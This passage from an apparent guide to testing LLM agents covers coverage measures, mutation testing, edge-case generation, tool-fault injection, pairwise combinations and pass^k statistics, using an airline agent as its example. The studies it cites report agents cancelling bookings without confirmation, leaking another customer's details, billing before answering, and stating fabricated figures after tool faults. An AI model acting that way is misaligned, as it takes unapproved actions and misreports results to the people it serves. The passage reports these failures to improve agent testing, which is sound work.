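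Individual projects varied widely around these averages. RD-Agent, which automates data research, had 5% line coverage, while the coding agent Kimi Code had 93%. All ten projects' tests replace the model with mocks, but Kimi Code's developers also wrote reusable helpers that produce valid model replies, realistic sequences of replies, and simulated servers. Tests can use these helpers to reach code deep in the harness. In OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with 57% coverage, the mocks are less organised, so developers often have to build a valid situation from scratch for each test.

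Coverage also depended on what the code did. The tests exercised every outcome of only 26% of the 700 decisions sampled. The figure was 38% for code that handles tool calls, 18% for error recovery and 14% for code that coordinates the agent's steps. A tool call has a fixed format, so a developer can easily write several versions. Error recovery depends on what happened earlier in the run, and a test takes more work to set up because it has to recreate those events. For the airline agent, the code most likely to go untested would be the code that handles a booking system timeout halfway through a cancellation.

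Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the uncovered code. It instructs the model to keep each test's situation valid, for instance by giving each tool call the fields the real harness would supply. It also lets the model look up the relevant definitions in the project. In two hours per project, the new tests raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by about 26 percentage points and branch coverage by about 25. Without the guidance and lookups, the gains were about half as large.

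The more important result comes from 250 real bugs that the projects had already fixed and that no existing test could expose. The researchers told each test generator which function or class contained the bug, but didn't describe the bug. A test counted only if it failed on the faulty version, it passed on the repaired one, and a person confirmed that it had exposed the same bug.

| Test generator | Bugs found, of 250 | False alarms |
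|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without guidance and lookups | 15 | 5 |
| Best existing tool for each programming language | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester did far better than the alternatives, but it still missed 207 bugs after being given the locations to search. On current versions of the agents, it found 88 unreported bugs, 69 of which the developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. One bug left passwords or keys in Browser Use's saved history if they were inside a nested list.

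All of these tests examine the harness, so even complete coverage wouldn't show whether the model calls `cancel_reservation` too early.

### Paths, states and combined scores

Some of what a suite should cover can't be listed in full, such as the routes an agent can take through a task or the conversations it might have. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) suggests measuring the variety of a benchmark's tool sequences, either by counting distinct short sequences or by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Fourteen tools give 196 possible pairs of consecutive calls, many of them pointless, so it also recommends that the tasks reflect common patterns of use.

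Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report by a single author, is mainly about reducing the cost of repeated trials through methods such as sequential testing, but it also defines five coverage measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools called ÷ tools available |
| Paths | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of distinct states seen and λ the number expected |
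| Boundaries | extreme input values tried ÷ extreme input values listed |
| Models | language models tested ÷ language models supported |

A method related to capture-recapture can estimate the unknown total number of paths. If the trials show *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). The reasoning is that if many paths have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet.

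Suppose the airline's trials show ten paths, four of them once and two of them twice. The estimated total is 10 + 16/4 = 14, so path coverage is 10/14, or 71%. If the next trial takes a new path, there are eleven paths, five of them seen once, and the estimated total rises to 11 + 25/4 = 17.25. Coverage falls to 64%, even though the suite has exercised one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen. The drop is reasonable, since the new path suggests that more remain, but coverage measured this way would be a poor target for a team that wants to see whether new tests help.

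The state measure's score depends on how many states the team expects the trials to reach. That expected number comes from earlier test runs, and a team that expects few states will get a high score. The score is 63% when the trials have reached exactly the expected number, and it never reaches 100%. Somebody also has to decide which differences between states matter. For example, two reservations should count as different states if only one of the passengers has flown, but probably not if only the passengers' names differ.

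AgentAssay combines the five figures into a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. Bhardwaj chose it because it penalises imbalance more than an ordinary average does, but the penalty can still be mild. A suite that tests one of five supported models and scores 100% on the other four measures gets 72% overall. The team would need the separate figures to see that it should test the other four models, because the overall score doesn't show which measure is low.

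### Seeded faults as a check on coverage

A test can exercise part of a system without detecting a fault in it. Suppose an agent retries a booking cancellation after a timeout. A test that triggers the retry but checks only that the program didn't crash will still pass if the retry cancels the booking twice. Developers can look for this weakness with mutation testing, in which they put a small fault into the system and see whether any test fails. The faulty version is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it has "killed" it.

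mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out changes that make no difference, such as replacing "cancel" in a prompt with a synonym the model treats identically. In practice, it is often impossible to be sure which changes these are.

In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, existing tests killed an average of 34% of the mutants in the model-dependent code. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that a test ran without noticing the fault. The tests therefore caught only a little over half of the faults they reached. Two projects can also have similar coverage and very different scores:

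| Agent | Lines covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% |

The same method works on prompts, tools and policies. For the airline agent, a team could seed three faults and run three of the tests described earlier. Two are end-to-end tests in which a customer asks to cancel a booking, made twenty hours ago in one test and thirty hours ago in the other. The third is the behavioural test that checks whether the agent asks before cancelling.

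| Seeded fault | Twenty-hour booking | Thirty-hour booking | Asks before cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the confirmation rule, so the agent stops asking | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Change the 24-hour limit to 48 hours | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Make `cancel_reservation` report success without cancelling | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Each fault makes exactly one test fail, so removing any of the three tests would leave a fault undetected. If the agent still asks for confirmation after the rule is removed, the first mutant will survive. The model may ask by default, in which case the change made no difference, so the team should read a few traces before blaming the test.

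In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of the ten workflows from their coverage study by removing or redirecting hand-offs, changing permissions, breaking tools, and swapping or deleting agents' instructions. They compared four suites over 29,601 runs. A suite with a test for every listed item killed every mutant. The best of the other three, a small set of tests like those a developer might write for a quick check, killed 72% when any change in tool calls or hand-offs counted as a kill, and 56% when only a forbidden tool call counted.

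The full suite's perfect score is unsurprising, because the mutants alter the same agents, links and hand-offs that the suite was designed to exercise. The paper therefore treats it as a reference point. The other suites' scores are more informative, especially for faults that remove a restriction, of which those suites caught only 19% to 28%. As the paper describes these faults, removing a restriction doesn't make the forbidden tool available, which takes a separate change. The low scores therefore show that the suites usually miss the loss of a safeguard, but not whether they would miss a forbidden call that succeeded.

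Randomness complicates all such scores. Suppose an agent passes each of fifty tests 90% of the time, and the "mutant" is an exact copy of it. If each test runs once on each version and the trials are independent, the chance of a false kill, where at least one test passes on the original and fails on the copy, is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)⁵⁰, or 99%. Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduce the problem by running each test three times and taking the majority result, but in this example the chance would still be 75%. Larger suites have more opportunities for false kills, which makes them look better than they are. A team can measure the effect by running its suite against an unchanged copy of the agent and counting the "faults" it finds.

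### Does higher coverage find more faults?

For ordinary software, coverage is a weak guide to how well a test suite finds faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) summarises research showing that the two aren't strongly correlated among suites of the same size. Larger suites tend to cover more and find more faults, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. Mutation scores do correlate with the detection of real faults.

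Even mutation scores may be less useful for code that language models write. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) selected suites that scored highly on line coverage, branch coverage or mutation. These suites triggered a moderate share of the faults in generated code but detected few of them, and the choice of measure made little difference.

Covering requirements appears to find more faults than covering code. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, generated tests for short programs written by language models. Tests aimed at the requirements in the prompt found 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests aimed at code coverage. Among suites of equal size, those that covered more requirements also found more faults.

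One of their examples suggests why. A prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers between two limits and returns −1 if the limits are in the wrong order. The generated code omits the order check. Two tests with correctly ordered limits run every line, so code coverage is 100%. A third test that would expose the fault can't raise that figure, because code coverage can't reveal missing code. An agent can have the same fault if its developers leave the rule about half-flown trips out of the prompt. Only a list drawn from the airline's policy would show that no test covers that rule.

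There is less evidence from agents themselves. Ranking the ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues by line coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutation score, except that SWE-agent and Browser Use swap places. Some of this apparently strong relationship is automatic, because a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. Coverage matched the detection of real bugs less closely. The best existing test generators added more than half as much coverage as HarnessTester but found fewer than a twentieth as many of the historical bugs. This comparison is rough because coverage and bug detection were measured in separate experiments, but the gap is too large to ignore.

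AgentAssay doesn't settle the question either. Bhardwaj asserts that higher coverage goes with finding more faults and cites an experiment as confirmation, but the reported results are tokens, cost and response times for five models, with no count of faults. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

None of these studies compares suites of equal size on real faults in an agent's behaviour. Until one does, low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test involves a customer with insurance, the team knows it has no evidence about insured cancellations, but an agent may still break several rules even when every rule has a test.

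### Repeated trials and the missing standard

The formula counts an item as covered if one test exercises it once. That is reasonable for deterministic code, which does the same thing every time. But an agent might hand a customer to the right specialist in only one run out of four. A single trial would then cover the hand-off 25% of the time, and four trials would cover it 68% of the time. More trials can only raise this kind of coverage, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the number of trials.

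Huo and colleagues make the same point about single runs and report that, as of August 2026, agent testing has no widely accepted standard for deciding when a suite is sufficient. Teams rely on their own judgement, and may sample traces, group similar user requests, or set an acceptable failure rate. Each approach can be sensible for one project, but the results aren't comparable between projects, so an "85% covered" agent from one supplier may have had less testing than a "60% covered" one from another.

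A record of what the tests covered avoids some of these problems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the industry group MLCommons, propose one that lists the conditions, actions and safeguards that the tests exercised and marks the gaps. It would cover normal work along with failed tools, conflicting instructions, outdated data and delayed hand-offs to people. For the airline agent, part of such a record might look like this, with invented figures:

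| Rule | Trials in which it applied | Trials in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before cancelling | 30 | 27 |
| Decline if no ground for cancellation applies | 10 | 10 |
| Transfer the case if the customer has flown part of the trip | 3 | 1 |
| Allow a cancellation that insurance covers | 0 | – |

Rule coverage here is three out of four, or 75%. The table also shows that the agent skipped confirmation three times, that it mishandled two of three half-flown trips, and that the next test should involve insurance. It can't show situations missing from the list, such as a customer who wants to cancel for one of two passengers. Whoever wrote the policy may never have thought of that request, and the team might learn of it only by comparing the list with real conversations.

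## Finding edge cases and turning them into tests

Teams use six main sources to find unlisted situations, such as a customer cancelling for one of two passengers. Each source tends to miss some of them.

| Source | Airline example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own use | An engineer notices that the agent asks for the user id twice | Things that only real customers do |
| Bug reports and complaints | "It cancelled my flight before I said yes" | Errors that customers don't notice or don't report |
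| Reading traces | The agent quotes a refund without looking up the fare | Rare failures |
| The written policy | The customer has already flown one leg | Requests that the policy's author never considered |
| Generated scenarios | An impatient customer has three bookings and mistypes an id | Oddities of real customers and real records |
| Injected tool failures | `cancel_reservation` times out | Mistakes the agent makes when its tools work |

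Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A set this small can detect the effects of early changes to an agent, which are usually large, but teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks. The checks that developers already do by hand before a release are the easiest to turn into tests. Teams can then add failures from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with those that hurt users most.

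Complaints are a skewed sample, though. They are sparse, tend to be about severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's cancellation request, the customer may believe the agent and never complain.

LangChain's developers use their own agents every day and treat each error as a possible test. They also adapt tasks from public benchmarks. They warn against adding hundreds of tests blindly, because the agent may then score higher without getting better at what its users need.

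### Reading traces and generating scenarios

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends a method for reading traces. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, usually stopping at the first error in each trace because later ones may follow from it. Only then does a language model search the remaining traces for similar problems, since its early suggestions could bias the reader. The reader groups the notes into types of failure, counts them, and continues until new traces stop adding types or changing them. The guide suggests a pool of about 100 varied traces. These are rules of thumb from experience, and the guide presents them as opinions.

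If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 traces has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). The guide recommends looking for rare failures by searching for signs such as repeated retries or unusually long conversations. It also recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, because a targeted search favours problems the team already knows how to look for.

Before launch, teams have no customer traces to read, so they generate scenarios. Google's Agent Platform can write test cases from an agent's instructions and tools, and a second model can simulate a customer with a given personality and plan. This is quick, but the generator has no access to a policy rule that the developers left out of the instructions.

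Asking a model for "test queries" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones. hamel.dev suggests first choosing how requests should vary, such as by type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the customer has written before. The team then writes about 20 combinations by hand and has a model propose more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a message. Generated cases can't show how common a failure is, and they are least reliable for specialised documents and for groups of users or dialects that the model knows poorly.

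The two guides disagree about writing tests for failures that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. The other guide generally advises against this, because language models can fail in too many ways to predict and the team may spend its effort on errors that never happen. It makes an exception for constraints where success is clear, such as never mentioning a competitor. The airline's confirmation rule and 24-hour limit are constraints of this kind, so it makes sense to test them before launch rather than wait until the agent wrongly cancels somebody's trip. Tests of tone or helpfulness can wait until there are traces to read.

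### AgentEval: finding boundaries by chatting

A program can also look for edge cases by talking to the agent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, describe such a program, called AgentEval. It looks for workflow boundaries using only the chat, without access to the agent's policy, code, tool calls or database. It works in four steps:

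1. **Explore.** One model sets a goal for each session and another plays the customer. There are usually 12 sessions of up to six turns. The first four follow fixed plans: ask what the agent can do, complete two ordinary jobs, and repeat an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. In the other eight, the model chooses something that earlier sessions have not covered well.
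2. **Build a graph.** A model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, so "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" get the same label. Each activity becomes a node. An edge joins two activities if one directly followed the other, and records what the customer did in between. One graph of the airline agent had 46 activities and 54 edges.
3. **Write tests.** AgentEval goes through the nodes, and a model writes tests for each. When a test needs earlier turns, it first replays the conversation up to that node. It then changes one thing the customer does. She might say yes before the agent has asked for confirmation, leave out an id, or insist after a refusal.
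4. **Run and judge.** A model plays the customer in a fresh session. A separate judge reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tried AgentEval on the four text-based τ³-bench agents, running it five times for each. They scored it using another model with access to the agent's code, policy, database and tool calls. This model removed invalid tests and counted how many different boundaries the rest covered. With at most 50 boundary tests per run, the valid tests covered 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries on average.

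The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what the graph contributed. One version wrote tests from the exploratory conversations alone. Another also used only those conversations, but picked a random turn to disturb. A third gave the model a written summary of the graph but didn't assign the model particular nodes.

| Agent | Conversations alone | Random turn | Graph summary | AgentEval |
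|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 38.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

AgentEval covered the most boundaries in every domain, but its lead in telecom is too small to be strong evidence of a difference, because the counts varied between repetitions with standard deviations of about 3 to 7.

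Covering more boundaries didn't reliably expose more faults. The researchers manually confirmed real faults in 43 of AgentEval's boundary-test runs across all agents and repetitions. The random-turn version covered the fewest boundaries in every domain but had 39 confirmed runs. Writing tests from the conversations alone gave 32, and the graph summary gave 21. Several runs may have exposed the same fault, so these aren't counts of different faults, but they are still a reason not to choose a test generator by its boundary count.

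The judge's false-alarm rate on boundary tests, the share of correctly handled runs that it failed, was 3% to 7%. These rates depend on the auditor, which agreed with the judge too often. It accepted 81 failed boundary tests as real faults, but the researchers could confirm only 43 of them. A person reading every failed boundary test, including those the auditor rejected, would have found a real fault in only a little over a third. That is still reasonable, since exploring an agent and running its boundary tests took less than two hours on average.

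AgentEval also writes functional tests, which replay jobs it has seen the agent complete. These covered between 72% and 95% of each agent's documented behaviours, with false-alarm rates of 1% to 6%. The researchers confirmed 43 of the 69 functional failures that the auditor had accepted. In one, a telecom customer asked the price of extra data, and the agent added the data and billed her $4.00 before answering.

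Some of the faults were in what the agent said. When a tester insisted that another customer's order was her own, the retail agent refused to help but revealed the owner's user id, city, state and ZIP code. A test that checked only for forbidden changes to the order would have passed.

### What the conversation doesn't show

Because the agents had few real faults, Lin and colleagues also added some deliberately. They changed a rule in the agent's prompt or made a tool return or write wrong data, then ran the related tests. On average, the tests detected the fault in 28.0 of the 32 agents with altered prompts but only 17.0 of the 29 with altered tools.

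The retail agent had the lowest score for tool faults, with 3.4 of 8 killed, for two reasons. It often worked out the correct value from context and ignored the tool's wrong one, so the judge passed the run. At other times it noticed a problem and transferred the customer to a person, as its policy requires, and the judge called the run inconclusive. The agent behaved well in both cases, but the team would not learn that its tool was broken.

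These were also the easier tool faults to find, because the researchers designed each one to be visible in the conversation. They seeded no faults that change a record without changing the agent's replies, since a judge that reads only the conversation can't detect them. Suppose a faulty tool reports a $240 refund to the agent but pays out $24. The agent tells the customer "$240", and nothing in the conversation looks wrong. Comparing the payment record with the expected amount would reveal the error.

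AgentEval also derives the expected prices and statuses from the agent's replies during exploration, so if a reply contained a wrong price, that price becomes the expected value in the tests.

The study doesn't measure how many of the surviving tool faults a database check would have caught. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *SSCBench*, using τ-bench's airline tasks. They blocked a change to a reservation but let the tool report success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that her flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, nothing the agent received contradicted the report. Even a judge with the tool results would have seen a request, a call reported as successful and an accurate summary of that call, because the only evidence that the change had failed was in the stored reservation.

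Whether the agent re-read that reservation depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs before relying on the report, and was misled once. DeepSeek-V4 Pro never re-read it in 30 runs and was misled every time. Small interface details mattered too. Removing a cue to re-read the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false success from 76 to 115 out of 115.

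In only 17 of the 101 runs had the agent seen the unchanged reservation before it relied on the report, so it can't have ignored that evidence in the other 84. A team could decide that trusting a success message is reasonable and that the booking system is at fault. If the team wants the agent to check, it should write that into the policy and test for the extra lookup.

### From one real fault to four tests

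One of AgentEval's boundary tests found a serious fault in the airline agent. The tester asked to cancel a business-class round trip for two passengers and gave a reason. The agent cancelled the $8,872 booking without first describing the action or asking for confirmation. In the next turn, the tester withdrew the request, apparently too late. The retail agent made a similar mistake with a $360.55 order and then said it couldn't undo the cancellation.

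An end-to-end test would miss this fault if the simulated customer really wanted to cancel, so the team needs one who changes her mind. It also needs a test that stops at the moment of decision. Two variants cover what happens after the agent asks:

```
behavioural test "asks before cancelling"
    start:    she has given her id, R1 and her reason;
              R1 is business class
    pass:     no call to cancel_reservation, and the reply
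              asks her to approve cancelling R1

end-to-end test "she changes her mind"
    customer: "Ask to cancel R1. Give your id and reason.
               After the agent's next message, say that
               you want to keep the trip."
    pass:     R1 is still active and no record has changed

variant 1 "a question is not a yes"   (behavioural)
    start:    the agent has asked her to approve cancelling R1;
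              she replies "OK, how much would I get back?"
    pass:     no call to cancel_reservation

variant 2 "she agrees"                (end-to-end)
    customer: "Ask to cancel R1. Say yes when the agent asks."
    pass:     R1, and only R1, is cancelled
```

In the second test, if she withdraws while the agent is still asking for her ID, the booking remains and the test passes without testing confirmation.

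The first row of the next table is the real fault. The others are invented, and each makes only one test fail.

| Fault | Asks first | Changes her mind | Question | Agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels as soon as it has the reason | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| It asks "Shall I go ahead?" without saying what it will cancel | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It asks properly, but carries out the original request before ending the conversation | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
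| It treats any reply except a refusal as consent | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `cancel_reservation` reports success without cancelling | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The behavioural test catches an agent that asks for approval vaguely, a fault that doesn't change the database. Only the test in which the customer changes her mind catches an agent that later returns to her first request. The test in which the customer replies with a question catches an agent that treats "OK" as permission. The booking should be cancelled only in the test where the customer agrees, so only that test can reveal a broken cancellation tool.

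### Making the tools fail

Tools break in real use, but test suites usually run against tools that work. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered needs such as security, speed and resilience, and few of those covered resilience. The simplest way to inject a failure is to have a small program sit between the agent and its tools and change a chosen response. Google's platform includes such a program, which can return made-up data, force an error or add a delay.

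Agents notice obvious failures more often than subtle ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks and injected a single fault into some runs. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce some errors of their own. Instructing the agents to check every result made no difference.

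In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents with nine types of tool fault and compared their answers with the correct ones. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the 2,100 runs with faults ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Incomplete data led to fabricated answers most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one case the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When agents were denied access to a file, they gave no answer or admitted that they couldn't get the data in 78.1% of runs.

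Both studies used mostly small or older models, so the exact rates may not hold for the best current agents. But the pattern is consistent, and it suggests injecting incomplete or outdated data first. For the airline, `get_user_details` could return only one of the customer's two reservations, or `get_reservation_details` could return yesterday's flight status. A timeout is worth testing too, but the agent is more likely to handle it.

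*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. After the developer makes a fix, the software injects the same fault again to check that the fix works. On the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised the pass rate for some faults from 30% to 100%. The agent still passed only 3 or 4 of 10 cases with out-of-date data, because retrying doesn't help when the tool returns the same stale answer each time.

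Teams also have to choose how often to inject each fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent. Under these faults, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although they still finished at least 88% of runs without crashing or timing out. A model with 120 billion parameters lost as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. The mix is harsher than normal operation because people are more likely to report bugs that persist, so an airline with its own error logs should base its mix on those instead.

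These tests can give misleading results if the agent never calls the affected tool, because the fault then doesn't occur. In Kraishan's study, the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of its trials. The test software should record whether the fault occurred and set aside trials where it didn't. Otherwise, those trials will count as successful recoveries.

A fault can also change the correct outcome. If `cancel_reservation` times out once, the trip should still end up cancelled. If the tool is down all day, no agent can cancel the trip, so the grader should pass an agent that tells the customer this or transfers her to a person, and fail one that claims success.

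### Choosing among 1,024 combinations

Edge cases often come from several unusual conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a team lists five things that can vary when a customer asks to cancel an economy ticket, with four values for each:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of booking | 2 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | 10 days |
| Insurance | None | Covers her reason | Doesn't cover it | None, but she says she has it |
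| Flight | On time | Cancelled by the airline | First leg flown | Delayed |
| Her reply when asked to confirm | Yes | No | Asks a question, then says no | Stops replying |
| `cancel_reservation` | Works | Times out | Returns an error | Reports success without cancelling |

Testing every combination would take 4⁵ = 1,024 tests. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different factors appears in at least one test. Any two of these factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and a test can cover only one of them, so the team needs at least 16 tests, and in this case 16 are enough. Each cell in the grid below is one test. The row sets the age of the booking, the column sets the insurance, and the three digits set the flight, her reply and the tool.

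| | Insurance 1 | Insurance 2 | Insurance 3 | Insurance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age 1** | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 |
| **Age 2** | 2 3 4 | 1 4 3 | 4 1 2 | 3 2 1 |
| **Age 3** | 3 4 2 | 4 3 1 | 1 2 4 | 2 1 3 |
| **Age 4** | 4 2 3 | 3 1 4 | 2 4 1 | 1 3 2 |

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing (2026)* lists several programs that generate such sets automatically, including ACTS and PICT. When the factors have different numbers of values, the smallest set may be larger than this simple calculation gives.

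Studies of ordinary software support testing every pair of settings, because most failures depend on only one or two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse. The share was much lower for a web server, where Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attribute about 40% of failures to a single value and another 30% to two values together. Testing pairs could miss the rest, which is nearly a third.

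The 16 tests above include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values. Suppose the agent handles each condition correctly on its own but wrongly cancels when the booking is 30 hours old, the insurance doesn't cover the reason and the flight is delayed. The test with the first two conditions has an on-time flight, so the set misses the fault. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 64 tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all software failures involve six or fewer conditions. There is no comparable figure for LLM agents, whose behaviour can also depend on wording and on the order of events.

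A test can also include a pair of conditions without testing it, because one condition prevents another from mattering. The agent should call `cancel_reservation` only if the customer qualifies and says yes, which happens in three of the 16 tests. The only test that combines "yes" with a tool that falsely reports success is in the last row, second column. The customer in that test has already flown the first leg, so a correct agent transfers her to a person and never calls the broken tool, which leaves the pair untested.

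It would be better to split the list into three sets. The first can vary the booking, the insurance and the flight to test whether the agent judges eligibility correctly. The second can use only customers who qualify, and vary their replies. The third can use qualifying customers who say yes, and make the tool fail in each of the three ways. For combinations where a mistake would be expensive, such as a large booking and an unclear reply, the team should write the test directly instead of relying on a pairwise set to include it.

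## Repeated runs, noise and cost

An agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, even if nothing about the agent or the test has changed. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many providers' models, regularly runs the airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old, and the agent should refuse. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, citing the 24-hour rule, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. A team that ran this task only once could have concluded either that the agent follows the rule or that it doesn't.

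### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They tested three models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points in a single run may be luck. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

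Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, but setting it to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable tests. The model should then always pick the most likely token, yet rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the output. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero that produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

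Lowering the temperature can also make the agent worse. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. It makes more sense to test with the production settings and run each test several times.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated trials. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
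- pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials succeed, is *p*ᵏ

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Over three trials, the chance that it succeeds every time (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@3) is 98%. Pass@k suits a coding agent that can try several fixes and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for an airline agent, because a customer whose trip it has wrongly cancelled doesn't benefit from a better second attempt.

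A team has to estimate both from a limited number of trials. Suppose the agent passes six of eight. Of the 56 ways to choose three of those trials, 20 contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed 75% pass rate gives 42%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

The calculation also has to be made for each task before averaging. DeepSWE-preview, with the other harness, solved 34.4% of tasks per trial, and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Raising 34.4% to the fifth power would give 0.5%. The difference arises because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which the average rate does not show.

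Some authors use these names differently. Red Hat uses "pass@k" for the share of *k* runs that pass, so its "pass@8" of 87.5% means seven of eight runs passed. Under the usual definition, an agent succeeds at pass@8 if at least one of the eight runs passes.

### Seven out of eight

Red Hat runs each query eight times by default and, in its main example, requires a pass rate of at least 85%, so the agent must pass at least seven runs (87.5%). Its sample settings also include thresholds of 75% and 90%, which would require six and eight passes if applied to a single query.

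This table gives the chance that an agent meets each requirement:

| True success rate | 6 of 8 (75% threshold) | 7 of 8 (85% threshold) | 8 of 8 (90% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 94% | 66% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 55% | 26% | 6% |

The 85% rule requires an agent to pass seven of eight trials. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails this test about one time in five, and one that succeeds 70% of the time passes it about one time in four. Red Hat advises teams to loosen a threshold that produces more than about 5% false failures. The rule stays within that limit only if the agent's true success rate is at least slightly above 95%. Requiring only six passes brings the 90% agent within the limit, but the 70% agent then passes more often than not. Reducing both false failures and false passes requires more trials.

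Bhardwaj proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. His testing software, AgentAssay, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the results. The verdict is pass if the whole range is above the threshold, fail if it is all below, and inconclusive if the range includes the threshold. Seven passes out of eight give a range of 53% to 98%, so the verdict against an 85% threshold is inconclusive. At an observed pass rate of 90%, it takes about 200 trials for the bottom of the range to reach 85%.

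### False alarms in a large suite

Suppose the airline has 200 tests, and a working agent passes each one 99% of the time. If each test runs once, all 200 pass in only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of builds (versions of the software that the team tests). The other 87% have at least one failure, even though the agent is no worse than before. Running each test eight times and requiring at least seven passes raises the share of builds that pass all 200 tests to 58%, but takes 1,600 trials per build.

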